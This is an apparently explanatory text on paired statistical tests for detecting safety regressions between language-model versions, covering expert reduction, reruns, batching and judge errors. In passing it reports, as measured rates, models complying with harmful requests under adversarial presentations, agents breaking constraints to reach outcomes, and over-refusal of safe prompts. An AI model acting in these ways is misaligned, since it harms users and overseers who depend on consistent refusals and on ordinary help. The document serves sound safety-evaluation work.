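Fisher's method detects neither change. A developer could instead run the pooled test and also test each group separately with a Bonferroni correction, which would show which group got worse. With ten groups, the threshold for each would be 0.005, and a group with 8 regressions and no improvements would fall below it, with a p-value of 1/256, or about 0.004. However, keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% would require splitting that 5% between the pooled test and the group tests. This would lower the group threshold, and the same result could then fail to reach significance.

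Pooling results across models can also hide changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured over-refusal on the 250 safe XSTest prompts. The average across all models was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but four individual models changed significantly. Over-refusal rose by 22.4 points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another.

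The pooled test gives the same result however the tester groups the prompts, but the results of the other two tests depend on the grouping. The tester should therefore fix the groups before the run, and always keep harmful and benign prompts apart.

### Dropping prompts that never flip

Prompts that don't flip have no effect on McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those that are unlikely to flip. They tried this on a version of MMLU-Pro in which the model writes out its answer. To find such prompts, they ran the original 8B model ten times at a temperature of 0.3. On 5,604 of the 12,032 questions, it was either always right or always wrong.

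Trimming 5,604 questions should leave 6,428, but the paper calculates its flip rates from 6,807 and does not explain the extra 379. Trimming cut the set by 47% if 6,428 is right, or by 43% if 6,807 is right.

The savings are substantial in either case. The trimmed set kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by the 8-bit cache (89%) and 2,116 of the 2,472 caused by 4-bit weights (86%). If trimming removes regressions and fixes in equal proportion, z falls by only 6% to 8%. The paper doesn't give b and c separately for the trimmed set, so readers can't check whether the proportions are equal.

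The proportion matters because a question that the old version always gets right can only produce a regression, and one that it always gets wrong can only produce a fix. The 8B model was wrong on most of MMLU-Pro, so trimming probably removed many questions of both kinds. A safety set is far less balanced. Suppose the old version refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts in all ten trial runs, answers 20 in all ten, and gives mixed results on 30. Trimming would keep only those 30. If an update made the model answer 12 of the 950 and changed nothing else, the full set would show 12 regressions and no fixes, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0002, while the trimmed set would show no flips.

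The Claude Opus update came close to this. On almost every run, Opus 4.6 had answered the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused. A tester who had trimmed the benchmark by rerunning Opus 4.6 would have discarded nearly all of those prompts.

Trimming suits compression better than retraining, because compression mostly adds small errors to an otherwise unchanged model, and small errors tend to change close decisions. Retraining can also change decisions that were not close. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites a finding by Razan and Shivam that 4-bit compression broke the refusals that were weakest at full precision.

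Sheng and Lu tested how well the old model's confidence predicts which of its correct answers a real update will break. They measured how often the old model was less confident in a randomly chosen answer that broke than in a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so 50% is chance. Across five updates within the same model family, the figure was 74% to 84% on MMLU-Pro when the model simply picked an option, but 44% to 64% on HumanEval's programming problems. The HumanEval figures are imprecise because each update broke only 10 to 17 answers, but they give little support for discarding questions the old model answered confidently.

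Safety can also decline sharply from one release to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same scenarios, and four of the newer models did worse. The misconduct rate rose most for a Grok model, by 22.8 points, and a GPT model, by 14.9.

A trimmed set is therefore reasonable for a developer who compares many compressed copies of one model and wants to reject the bad ones with less testing. A retrained version needs the full frozen set, including the prompts that every earlier version passed. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on a fresh set alongside the permanent one. The fresh set could expose failures on requests that the permanent set doesn't cover.

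## Running fewer experts in open models: a safety loss that accuracy tests missed

Operators can make a model cheaper to run by compressing it or, if it is a mixture-of-experts model, by using fewer of its experts. Such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, uses 4 of the 60 experts in each layer. An operator can cut that to 3 by changing one line in the serving software, and the model then generates text faster.

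Running fewer experts barely reduces accuracy. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) recommends keeping about two thirds of the selected experts, based on tests of general ability. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested how that setting affects refusals.

Each original model and its reduced version received the same 472 harmful requests, drawn from two public sets. Each request came in a plain form and in two adversarial forms, A and B, designed to weaken refusals. Both versions used greedy decoding (a temperature of zero). Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each response as safe or harmful, and a second classifier provided a check. Two human annotators also labelled 587 of the responses without knowing which version had written them.

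### Three regressions with little loss of accuracy

The original model is the old version here and the reduced model the new one, so b counts the requests that only the reduced model answered harmfully. Under presentation A, harmful compliance rose significantly in three of the seven models in the main analysis:

| Model | Experts per token | Harmful compliance | b | c | Net change (points) | MMLU accuracy |
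|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 46.6% → 65.0% | 101 | 14 | +18.4 | 58.2% → 57.6% |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 24.2% → 33.7% | 56 | 11 | +9.5 | 51.9% → 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 43.6% → 50.2% | 63 | 32 | +6.6 | 52.8% → 50.9% |

Qwen1.5-MoE answered 220 of the 472 requests harmfully before the change and 307 after it. The difference of 87 is 101 regressions minus 14 fixes, and McNemar's z is 87/√115, or 8.1. The exact two-sided p-value is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

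Accuracy would have been a poor guide to how refusals changed in two modified versions of Qwen1.5-MoE. Running fewer experts lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by only 0.6 points. The over-refusal test would also have reassured an operator, because refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 24.0% to 18.8%. The official 4-bit copy lost more accuracy, 1.5 points on MMLU, but its harmful compliance under presentation A fell by 8.5 points (b = 17, c = 57).

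The effect also varied widely between models. Under presentation A, Moonlight and Qwen3 became safer with fewer experts, while Ling-lite and GPT-OSS showed no significant change. The team reports a Cochran's Q of 93.3 for this variation across all nine models it studied. This Q comes from meta-analysis and tests whether separate studies share one underlying effect, unlike the Q used to compare several versions on one prompt set. The nine models plainly do not share one effect, so a good result on one model is weak evidence of a good result on another.

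A largely overlapping group of researchers found a similar loss in models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) ran one such model for two loops instead of four. The model kept 89% of its accuracy on school mathematics, but harmful compliance on 260 requests rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

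Those two rates give a lower limit on McNemar's statistic. They correspond to about 10 and 53 harmful answers, so b − c is about 43. There cannot be more flips than harmful answers in total, so b + c is at most 63 and z is at least 43/√63, or 5.4. (The counts are approximate because the team left out incoherent answers.) The same calculation works whenever a paper reports two rates on shared prompts but not the number of flips, although the limit is only useful when failures are rare or the change is large.

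The human labels support the result for Qwen1.5-MoE but weaken the one for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the first annotator's labels give a rise of 13.6 points (95% interval 9.5 to 19.1). About 2 of those points come from a single response pair. The annotators checked 20 of the 206 pairs in which the classifier had labeled both responses harmful and found one regression, which the estimate scales up to the other 186. The rise is 11.4 points if we count only the pairs in which the classifier labeled the two responses differently.

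For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the first annotator confirmed 27 regressions and 15 fixes among the classifier's 95 flips, a rise of 2.5 points in harmful answers (exact p = 0.088). Whether this model got worse depends partly on whether partial answers count as harmful. If they do, which is how the classifier usually treated them, the rise is 4.7 points and statistically significant.

### DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Holm's correction for 21 tests

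DeepSeek-V2-Lite is also the model for which pairing mattered most. An analyst with only the two rates, 43.6% and 50.2%, would average them to 46.9% and calculate:

z = 0.0657/√(2 × 0.469 × 0.531/472) = 2.02

The unpaired test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.043. The paired test, which uses only the 95 requests where the two versions' outcomes differ, gives z = 31/√95 = 3.18 and an exact p-value of 0.0019. The paired variance is about 2.5 times smaller because the two versions tend to fail on the same requests.

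Either p-value would pass a 5% threshold if this were the only test. But the team planned 21 tests, one for each of seven models in each of three presentations, so each needs a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction would set that threshold at 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives and rejects at least as many null hypotheses.

To apply it, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/21, the next below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold and treats that one and all larger ones as not significant. These are the first 11 of the 21:

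| Rank | Model and presentation | b | c | Exact p | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen1.5-MoE, A | 101 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0024 |
| 2 | OLMoE, A | 56 | 11 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Qwen3, B | 1 | 18 | 0.00008 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | Qwen3, A | 4 | 24 | 0.00018 | 0.0028 |
| 5 | Qwen1.5-MoE, B | 53 | 21 | 0.00026 | 0.0029 |
| 6 | Moonlight, A | 11 | 36 | 0.00035 | 0.0031 |
| 7 | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, A | 63 | 32 | 0.00192 | 0.0033 |
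| 8 | Ling-lite, B | 67 | 35 | 0.00199 | 0.0036 |
| 9 | Moonlight, plain | 15 | 38 | 0.00219 | 0.0038 |
| 10 | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, plain | 21 | 5 | 0.00249 | 0.0042 |
| 11 | OLMoE, B | 64 | 39 | 0.0176 | 0.0045 |

Ten changes are significant, six of them regressions and four improvements. The tenth, on plain requests to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, would have narrowly failed the Bonferroni correction. OLMoE's result of 64 to 39 under presentation B fails and ends the procedure, though it would have looked convincing as a single test. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's result under presentation A passes easily, but its unpaired p-value of 0.043 would have been far above the threshold.

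The thresholds can loosen without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%. Suppose that 8 of the 21 reductions truly changed nothing. When the procedure first reaches one of those 8, it can have rejected at most the other 13, so at least 8 tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/8. The chance that any of the 8 p-values falls below 0.05/8 is at most 8 × 0.05/8, or 5%. The same argument holds for any number of harmless reductions. It does not require the tests to be independent, which matters here because the same requests appear in all 21.

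A correction for multiple tests depends on which tests are listed, and the team fixed its list after the first two models had run. Those were evidently Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, since neither appears in a separate analysis of the five later models. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁷ would remain significant under any plausible list. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the better evidence is a later test on 889 new requests, with an analysis the team specified in advance. In that test, the reduced model's harmful compliance rose by 5.8 points (Holm-corrected p = 0.0002).

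### Rerunning an unchanged model

When Amazon simply reran an unchanged model, some outcomes flipped. To measure this noise in their own tests, Potraghloo and colleagues ran each original model four more times with the requests in a different order. Seven models, three presentations and four reruns give 84 comparisons of a model with itself.

Up to 12.5% of labels changed in a single comparison, but the changes mostly cancelled out. The largest net change was 2.75 points, or 13 requests out of 472. Four of the 84 exact tests had p-values below 0.05. A 5% false alarm rate would give 4.2, but the exact test's real rate is lower, so four is slightly more than expected. The three regressions remain whichever of the five original runs serves as the baseline. Qwen1.5-MoE's rise ranges from 17.4 to 19.1 points, OLMoE's from 9.1 to 10.2 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's from 5.7 to 7.2.

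McNemar's test remains valid despite random flips of this kind. Suppose an unchanged model has a 30% chance of answering a certain request harmfully on any run. In two independent runs, the chance that only the second answer is harmful is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and the chance that only the first is harmful is also 21%. A flip is therefore equally likely to go in either direction. If flips on different requests are also independent, the p-value is correct, and a tester does not need to subtract the rerun flips from b and c. The noise does increase b + c, which makes a real regression harder to detect.

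Reruns also help when b and c are equal. On plain requests, the reduced Qwen1.5-MoE had 14 regressions and 14 fixes, so its failure rate did not change. But the reduction changed 28 labels, while a rerun of the original model changed only 9. The team applied McNemar's test to this difference too, classifying each request by whether its label changed only under the reduction, only in the rerun, in both or in neither. The p-value was 0.00002, which indicates that the reduction changed which plain requests the model answered, even though the total stayed the same.

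The noise level is uncertain, however. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, built an automatic check that rejects a serving change if it flips too many more answers than a rerun does. The check rejected a configuration in which nothing had changed, because it had estimated the normal number of flips from a single pair of runs. That pair happened to differ on only 25 of 3,380 questions, while another pair of runs of the same configuration differed on 62. Rane recommends at least three runs for the baseline.

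McNemar's test fails when something pushes many answers in one run the same way, because the flips are then no longer independent and the whole run can come out high or low. This seems to have happened with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, one of two models the team added later. All four reruns of the original model had lower harmful compliance than its first run, by 1.5 to 3.6 points, and one comparison had 3 regressions and 20 fixes (p = 0.0005). The reduced version, with 4 of 6 experts, looked 0.6 points safer than that first run but was 1.2 points less safe than the average of the original's five runs.

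Suppose each run has its own random shift with a standard deviation of τ. The variance of the measured net change is then:

f/N + 2τ²

where f is the flip rate without the shift. McNemar's test estimates only the first term. If f is 5% and τ is 1 percentage point, a two-sided test at the 5% threshold gives a false alarm about 25% of the time with 472 prompts. With 4,720 prompts the rate is about 66%, because a larger set shrinks the first term but not the second. Adding prompts makes the test more confident about a difference that belongs to the run and not to the update.

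Random sampling produced a much larger shift of this kind. In an extra experiment at a temperature of 0.7, the team gave every request in a run the same random seed, so all 472 answers shared the same random draws. The original Qwen1.5-MoE had a harmful-compliance rate of 53.8% with one seed, 49.6% with another and 39.0% with a third. A tester who ran the model on the first seed, then reran it unchanged on the third, would have reported an improvement of nearly 15 points. When the team compared the original with the version running fewer experts on the same seed, harmful compliance rose by between 16.5 and 17.6 points for all three seeds.

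A single rerun often cannot reveal a shared effect. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs in which 221 of 4,116 outcomes flipped, and notes that a bad period on the service relaying the requests would look the same as a higher chance of flipping on each question. In tests of web agents, the websites may change as the agents use them. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) points out that this drift shifts results in one direction, whereas a threshold based on reruns relies on the two runs being interchangeable. Alternating several runs of the old and new versions protects against both problems better than running all of one version and then all of the other.

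Small retests are even less informative. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the same 18 flawed items twice. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, for a McNemar p-value of 1, although 7 of the 18 verdicts changed. With only 7 changes, the test could have detected a consistent shift only if all of them had gone in the same direction.

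### An interval for the net change

A developer needs a confidence interval to judge how large a regression might be, because a p-value does not show this. The interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true net change in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%.

The simplest version, the Wald interval, uses the variance of the net change, where δ is the measured net change and f the flip rate:

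δ ± 1.96 × √((f − δ²)/N)

For Qwen1.5-MoE, the Wald interval runs from 14.3 to 22.6 points. The Wald method works well with that many flips but is unreliable when there are few. Under presentation B, GPT-OSS and its reduced version had the same outcome on all 472 requests. Both f and δ are zero, so the Wald interval runs from zero to zero, as if the test had proved that the two versions never differ. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws prompts at random from the original set, gives the same interval because there are no flips in the set to draw.

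Toshiro Tango's interval, published in 1998, avoids this. Instead of estimating the variance once, it tests every possible value θ of the true net change and keeps those that the data do not reject. The statistic, which *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives in terms of the paired counts, is:

T(θ) = (b − c − Nθ)/√(N(2q + θ(1 − θ)))

The numerator is the gap between the observed b − c and the value expected if θ were true. In the denominator, q is the best estimate of the fix rate on the same assumption. The regression rate would then be q + θ and the flip rate 2q + θ. Subtracting θ² gives the variance in the formula. To find q:

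q = (√(B² − 4AC) − B)/(2A)

where A = 2N, B = (2N − b + c)θ − b − c, and C = −cθ(1 − θ). The 95% interval contains every θ for which T lies between −1.96 and 1.96, and a computer finds the two ends by trial.

When θ is zero, q is half the flip rate and T becomes (b − c)/√(b + c), which is McNemar's z. Tango's interval therefore excludes zero exactly when the asymptotic McNemar test is significant. The interval is 14.4 to 22.7 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.6 to 10.7 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For GPT-OSS, which had no flips, it is −0.8 to 0.8 points, so a half-point regression could easily have gone undetected in 472 requests.

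Tango's interval assumes the prompts are independent, so it is too narrow if the set contains groups of near-identical requests or if a shared effect has shifted one run.

### Testing whether the repair worked

The harmful changes mostly began early in the response. Of the 101 responses that turned harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. The team's fix, SafeStart, therefore uses the usual number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the reduced number. It kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed when the hardware handled 8 or 32 requests at a time.

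Finding no significant difference from the original model would not show that the repair works, since the test might lack power. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by at least a fixed margin, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. The team set this non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening the developer will accept, at 3 percentage points.

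The method comes from medicine. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which stroke patients have two ward rounds on the same day, one in person and one by video. The study tests whether neurologists' assessments are correct nearly as often by video as in person. The standard test for such data, from Jun-mo Nam, uses the same statistic as Tango's interval, with θ set to the margin. With a margin of zero, it reduces to McNemar's test.

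The tester calculates a 90% interval and checks whether its upper end is below the margin. The interval leaves 5% on each side, so this amounts to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The team collected 889 new requests that had played no part in designing the repair, and fixed the analysis on October 28, 2026, before generating any responses. These are the results under presentation A. The values of b and c follow from the published net changes and upper ends, by solving Tango's formula for c:

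| Repaired model | b | c | Net change (points) | Upper end of 90% interval | T at 3 points | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23 | 18 | +0.56 | 1.80 | −3.0 | yes |
| OLMoE | 27 | 20 | +0.79 | 2.10 | −2.6 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 56 | 33 | +2.59 | 4.37 | −0.4 | no |

A model passes if T is below −1.645. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's estimated rise of 2.59 points is within the margin, but the interval extends to 4.37, so a rise of 4 points is also compatible with the data.

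The repaired DeepSeek-V2-Lite is probably a little less safe than the original. The interval for the rise starts at about 0.9 points, so it excludes zero, but failing the test does not show that the true rise exceeds 3 points. McNemar's test on 56 regressions and 33 fixes gives a p-value of about 0.02, before any correction for testing three models. The repair removed only 56% of the harm that the reduction caused on these requests, compared with more than 90% for the other two models.

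An equivalence test also guards against a change in the opposite direction, by requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −3 and +3 points. On the original 472 requests, the repaired Qwen1.5-MoE passed, with an interval from −2.55 to 1.23, and so did DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from −1.64 to 2.94. OLMoE failed because its interval ended at 3.23. The results for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE were reversed on the new requests, so a narrow pass or failure on one prompt set deserves little weight. With a different method of skipping experts, the repaired OLMoE failed the non-inferiority test, with an interval that ended at 3.01.

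A change can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent to zero. In Rane's study, one way of speeding up text generation raised accuracy by 0.42 points, with a 90% interval from 0.12 to 0.73. The interval excludes zero but lies inside Rane's equivalence margin of 1 point. A compressed cache in the same study lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, with an interval from −1.02 to 0.11. That interval includes zero and extends just past the margin, so it shows neither a significant change nor equivalence, and a developer would need to test more questions to settle it.

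The number of prompts needed depends on the distance between the true change and the margin:

N ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × f/(margin − δ)²

With a flip rate of 10% and 80% power, a test needs about 690 prompts to show that the failure rate has risen by less than 3 points, if the repair restores the original rate exactly. It needs about 1,550 if a true rise of 1 point remains. If DeepSeek-V2-Lite's true rise is the 2.59 points that the team measured, the test would need nearly 40,000 prompts, and a developer would do better to improve the repair.

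The 3-point margin is a matter of judgment. It is slightly more than the largest net change in the 84 reruns, so a much smaller margin would have been hard to test with a few hundred requests. But the same margin applies to every model, whatever its starting rate. The original OLMoE answered 13.0% of the new requests harmfully, so a rise of 3 points would increase its harmful answers by about 23%. For Qwen1.5-MoE, which started at 43.6%, the same rise would increase them by about 7%. A developer whose model rarely fails would need a far smaller margin, and therefore far more prompts.

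A pass also applies only to the kinds of request tested. Under presentation B, the repaired Ling-lite was 12.5 points worse than the original model, while the unrepaired reduced version was 6.8 points worse.

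## Batching and judge studies: flips that are not changes in behaviour

When Potraghloo and colleagues reran unchanged models, up to an eighth of the labels changed. Some label changes do not reflect a change in the model's behaviour. If the model refuses both times in different words and the judge recognises only one of the refusals, the paired table counts a flip. Two projects from 2026, one on batching and one on judges, give an idea of how common such flips are and how much they can affect a release decision.

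### Sixty-three candidate flips, 17 of them real

Serving software usually answers several requests together in a batch because this is much faster. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A computer rounds each sum, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Even at temperature zero, that difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

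Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching changes refusals. The "old version" in the paired table is a model given each prompt alone, and the "new version" is the same model given that prompt in a batch of 2 to 32.

In three small Llama and Qwen models, the safety label changed in 0.51% of comparisons, against 0.14% for ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. For harmful requests, an automatic scorer had assigned the labels by searching for common refusal phrases. One reviewer read 63 candidate flips and found 17 real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, many of them refusals that the model had reworded. Correcting for these errors lowers the flip rate to about 0.16%, close to the rate for ordinary questions. Kadadekar does not give the direction of the 17 real flips, so a McNemar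 test cannot be run on the reviewed counts.

*Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), a longer account of the same study, describes five false flips caused by a scoring bug at an earlier stage. The scorer looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model sometimes wrote a curly one. All five flips came from one prompt run at several batch sizes, and each was counted as a move from refusal to compliance. Fixing the bug changed the split from 31 unsafe and 18 safe flips to 26 and 18, and raised the one-sided exact p-value from 0.043 to 0.15. With a 5% threshold, a developer would have blocked the release because of the bug.

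### Direction: 159 to 81 and 28 to 3

Kadadekar then extended the comparison to 15 models. On safety prompts, 159 flips went towards refusal and 81 away from it. McNemar's statistic is 78²/240 = 25.4, with a p-value of about one in a million.

That p-value overstates the evidence because each prompt ran at five batch sizes besides the baseline, so one prompt could produce five flips on one model. In the worst case, every prompt that flipped did so in the same direction at all five sizes. The statistic is then 78²/(5 × 240) = 5.1, with a p-value of 0.024. This calculation still treats the 15 models as independent, although they all received the same prompts.

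The labels are a larger problem. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), the full account of the 15-model study, uses only phrase matching to label responses, with no model or human as a second judge. If the share of real flips were the same as in the three-model study, only about 65 of the 240 would be real, and their direction is unknown. Also, 250 of the 470 safety prompts test social bias or truthfulness, where a new refusal is not necessarily an improvement. The 159-to-81 split is good evidence that the labels moved towards refusal, but much weaker evidence that the models became more cautious.

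It also conflicts with the three-model study, where the corrected labels leaned slightly towards compliance. Across the 15 models, safety labels flipped about as often as labels on ordinary questions (0.75% against 0.80%), and the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often batching changed its wording at all (correlation 0.91), which a developer can measure without a judge.

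A further study varied the other requests in the batch. Kadadekar reports no overall effect on safety, but notes that 28 of 31 flips were in the unsafe direction. These findings look compatible only because the analysis splits the data differently for each. McNemar's exact test on all 31 flips gives a two-sided p-value of about five in a million. *Technical Report 143* instead reports 21 separate McNemar tests, none significant after Holm's correction. Dividing 31 flips among three models and three kinds of batch leaves only three or four in each table, too few for an exact two-sided test to reach significance at the 5% level.

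The three kinds of batch in the pooled result share one baseline run, so if a model happened to refuse a borderline request sent alone, that prompt could count as an unsafe flip three times. Allowing for that, the statistic is at least 25²/(3 × 31) = 6.7, or a p-value of about 0.01. The excess of unsafe flips therefore deserves a follow-up, preferably with better control of the batches, because it could be confirmed from the logs that requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases.

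### A kernel that removed the flips

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip. A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) describes this approach in detail. Kadadekar used such kernels to check whether rounding was the cause.

The test took 55 prompt-and-batch combinations on which the corrected scorer still recorded a flip, and ran each one alone and in its batch, first with standard serving software and then with batch-invariant kernels. Standard serving reproduced 22 of the 55 flips. The batch-invariant kernels produced none. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) sets this out as a paired table in which the outcome is itself a flip:

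| | Batch-invariant: label flips | Batch-invariant: label stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard: label flips** | 0 | 22 |
| **Standard: label stays** | 0 | 33 |

The exact two-sided p-value is 2/2²², or about one in two million. The response texts are even better evidence, because standard serving changed 25 of them and the batch-invariant kernels changed none. The labels therefore could not have differed under the batch-invariant kernels, however poor the scorer.

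This result establishes what caused the flips on that equipment, but not that the 22 flips were changes in behaviour, because the 55 candidates they came from included flips that no reviewer had confirmed. Of the 22, 4 involved jailbreak prompts, 10 came from questions about social bias and 8 from questions about truthfulness. The other 33 candidates did not flip again under standard serving, possibly because the original study ran on a laptop chip and the new one on a data-centre chip.

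Batch-invariant kernels remove one source of noise from both sides of a comparison between two model versions. They also cut throughput by about a third, according to Banterhearts Research Lab, so most developers serve their models without them. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and kernels that users will get. Batching noise then stays in b and c, like any other rerun noise.

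### How judge errors change b and c

Suppose an update makes a model fail 10 of 1,000 harmful prompts that the old version handled safely, and changes nothing else. The true counts are b = 10 and c = 0, and the one-sided exact p-value is about 0.001. Now suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, at random and at the same rate for both versions.

On each of the 990 prompts where both responses are safe, the judge flags only the new response with probability 0.02 × 0.98, or 1.96%, and only the old one with the same probability. That adds about 19 false regressions and 19 false fixes. Nearly all of the 10 real regressions remain in b, so the expected split is about 29 apparent regressions to 19 apparent fixes.

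A different judge can produce an apparent regression when behaviour has not changed. Suppose both versions are safe on all 1,000 prompts, but the judge flags 4% of the new version's responses and 2% of the old version's. The expected b is 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.98 ≈ 39, and the expected c is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.96 ≈ 19.

| True change | Judge | b | c | One-sided exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 regressions | makes no errors | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |
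| 10 regressions | flags 2% of safe responses from both versions | 29 | 19 | 0.10 |
| none | flags 4% of the new version's safe responses, 2% of the old's | 39 | 19 | 0.006 |

When errors are random, more prompts make a true regression easier to detect. With 1,000 prompts and a 2% error rate, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a true regression rate of 1% only about 40% of the time. It reaches 80% power with about 3,100 prompts. When the error rate depends on the version, more prompts make false alarms more likely. The judge in the last row causes a false alarm about 83% of the time with 1,000 prompts and almost always with 4,000.

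Both effects follow from a short formula. If a version's true failure rate is r, and the judge flags a share e of safe responses and misses a share m of harmful ones, the failure rate it reports is:

e + (1 − e − m)r

When e and m are the same for both versions, subtracting the old rate from the new one removes the first term and multiplies the true net change by 1 − e − m. When e differs between versions, most of that difference is added to the measured net change.

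If the judge is poor enough, the multiplier alone can hide a serious regression. *PROBE* (2026) compared a language-model judge with two human annotators on 207 cases in which an AI agent may have broken a policy. The judge reported violations in 77% of cases and the humans in 20%. It flagged 121 of the 165 cases that the humans cleared and missed 4 of the 42 real violations. That makes e 73%, m 10%, and the multiplier about 0.17. If those error rates applied to both versions of an agent, a true rise of 10 percentage points in violations would be measured as about 1.7 points.

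Missed failures also create false flips when both versions are unsafe. If the two versions share 200 failures and the judge misses 10% of them at random, these misses add about 18 false regressions and 18 false fixes. This matters most for jailbreak sets, where shared failures are common.

All these counts assume that the judge's errors on the two responses are independent, which is close to the worst case for random errors. A consistent judge gives identical responses the same label, so any errors on them cancel. In Kadadekar's three-model study, batching left more than 90% of responses unchanged word for word. A retrained model rewords nearly everything, so the judge's errors cancel less often. They may still cancel on some prompts, for instance if the judge tends to label any response on that topic unsafe.

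Rewording also makes error rates likely to differ between versions. *Know Thy Judge* found that changing only the style of a response could shift a safety judge's error rate by up to 0.24, far more than the 2-point gap in the example. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that features such as an apology can sway safety judges. Responses that apologise tend to be safe, so a judge can agree well with humans on existing data while partly relying on the apology. An update that makes a model apologise less could then look like a loss of safety. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,642 human-verified labels, found that judges became unreliable when the tested model, attack and type of request varied.

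### SURE: ten updates and twelve judge policies

Changing the judge can affect a decision much more than changing the statistical test. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, 2026) proposes a release check that runs both versions on a frozen prompt set, applies an exact paired test to the flips, and returns a verdict of release, block or escalate. The developer must declare the paired counts and a judge policy, which fixes how responses are labelled.

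Across 10 pairs of models, each with 12 single-judge policies, the test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Replacing the exact test with another paired test gave the same decision in 95 of 96 comparisons, so the choice between exact, asymptotic and mid-p values hardly mattered here.

The number of judge policies that blocked an update ranged from 0 out of 12 for one model pair to 11 out of 12 for another. The policies nearly all agreed at both ends of this range and disagreed mostly on the pairs in between, so the range does not measure how much they disagreed. Given the total of 56 blocks, the number of combinations of policy and model pair that went against the majority for their pair could be from 6 to 46. Even 6 is 5% of the combinations, compared with about 1% for a change of test.

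Han and colleagues had five people label 300 cases without knowing each case's source, because a vote among the 12 policies would not settle which ones were right. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.823. This agreement is high enough to make the people's labels a reasonable standard for the judges.

The audit found judge policies that were stable but uninformative. In the extreme case, a judge that passes every response would give b = 0 and c = 0 on every update. Its labels would be the same on every rerun, and every version of McNemar's test would lead to the same decision, but it couldn't detect any regression. Agreement between tests and between reruns therefore can't replace checking the labels against human judgement.

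### Reruns, second judges and blind review

Rerunning the models does not expose a biased judge, because a judge that is harsher on the new version's style will be just as harsh the second time. Rerunning the judge on the same responses measures the randomness in its verdicts. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set its judge's temperature, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0, and verdicts on some borderline items disagreed in up to about half of 20 runs. Lowering the temperature to zero helped, but verdicts on 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still changed. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts reduces this noise but does not remove any consistent bias.

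If the tester labelled the old version's responses months earlier, judging them again can also reveal drift in the labelling. In *Beyond the Document* (2026), the judges regraded 60 earlier answers from each set, mixed in with a new batch, without knowing which were which. Between 97% and 100% of the pass-or-fail labels matched the original ones. A lower match would have been a reason to regrade everything.

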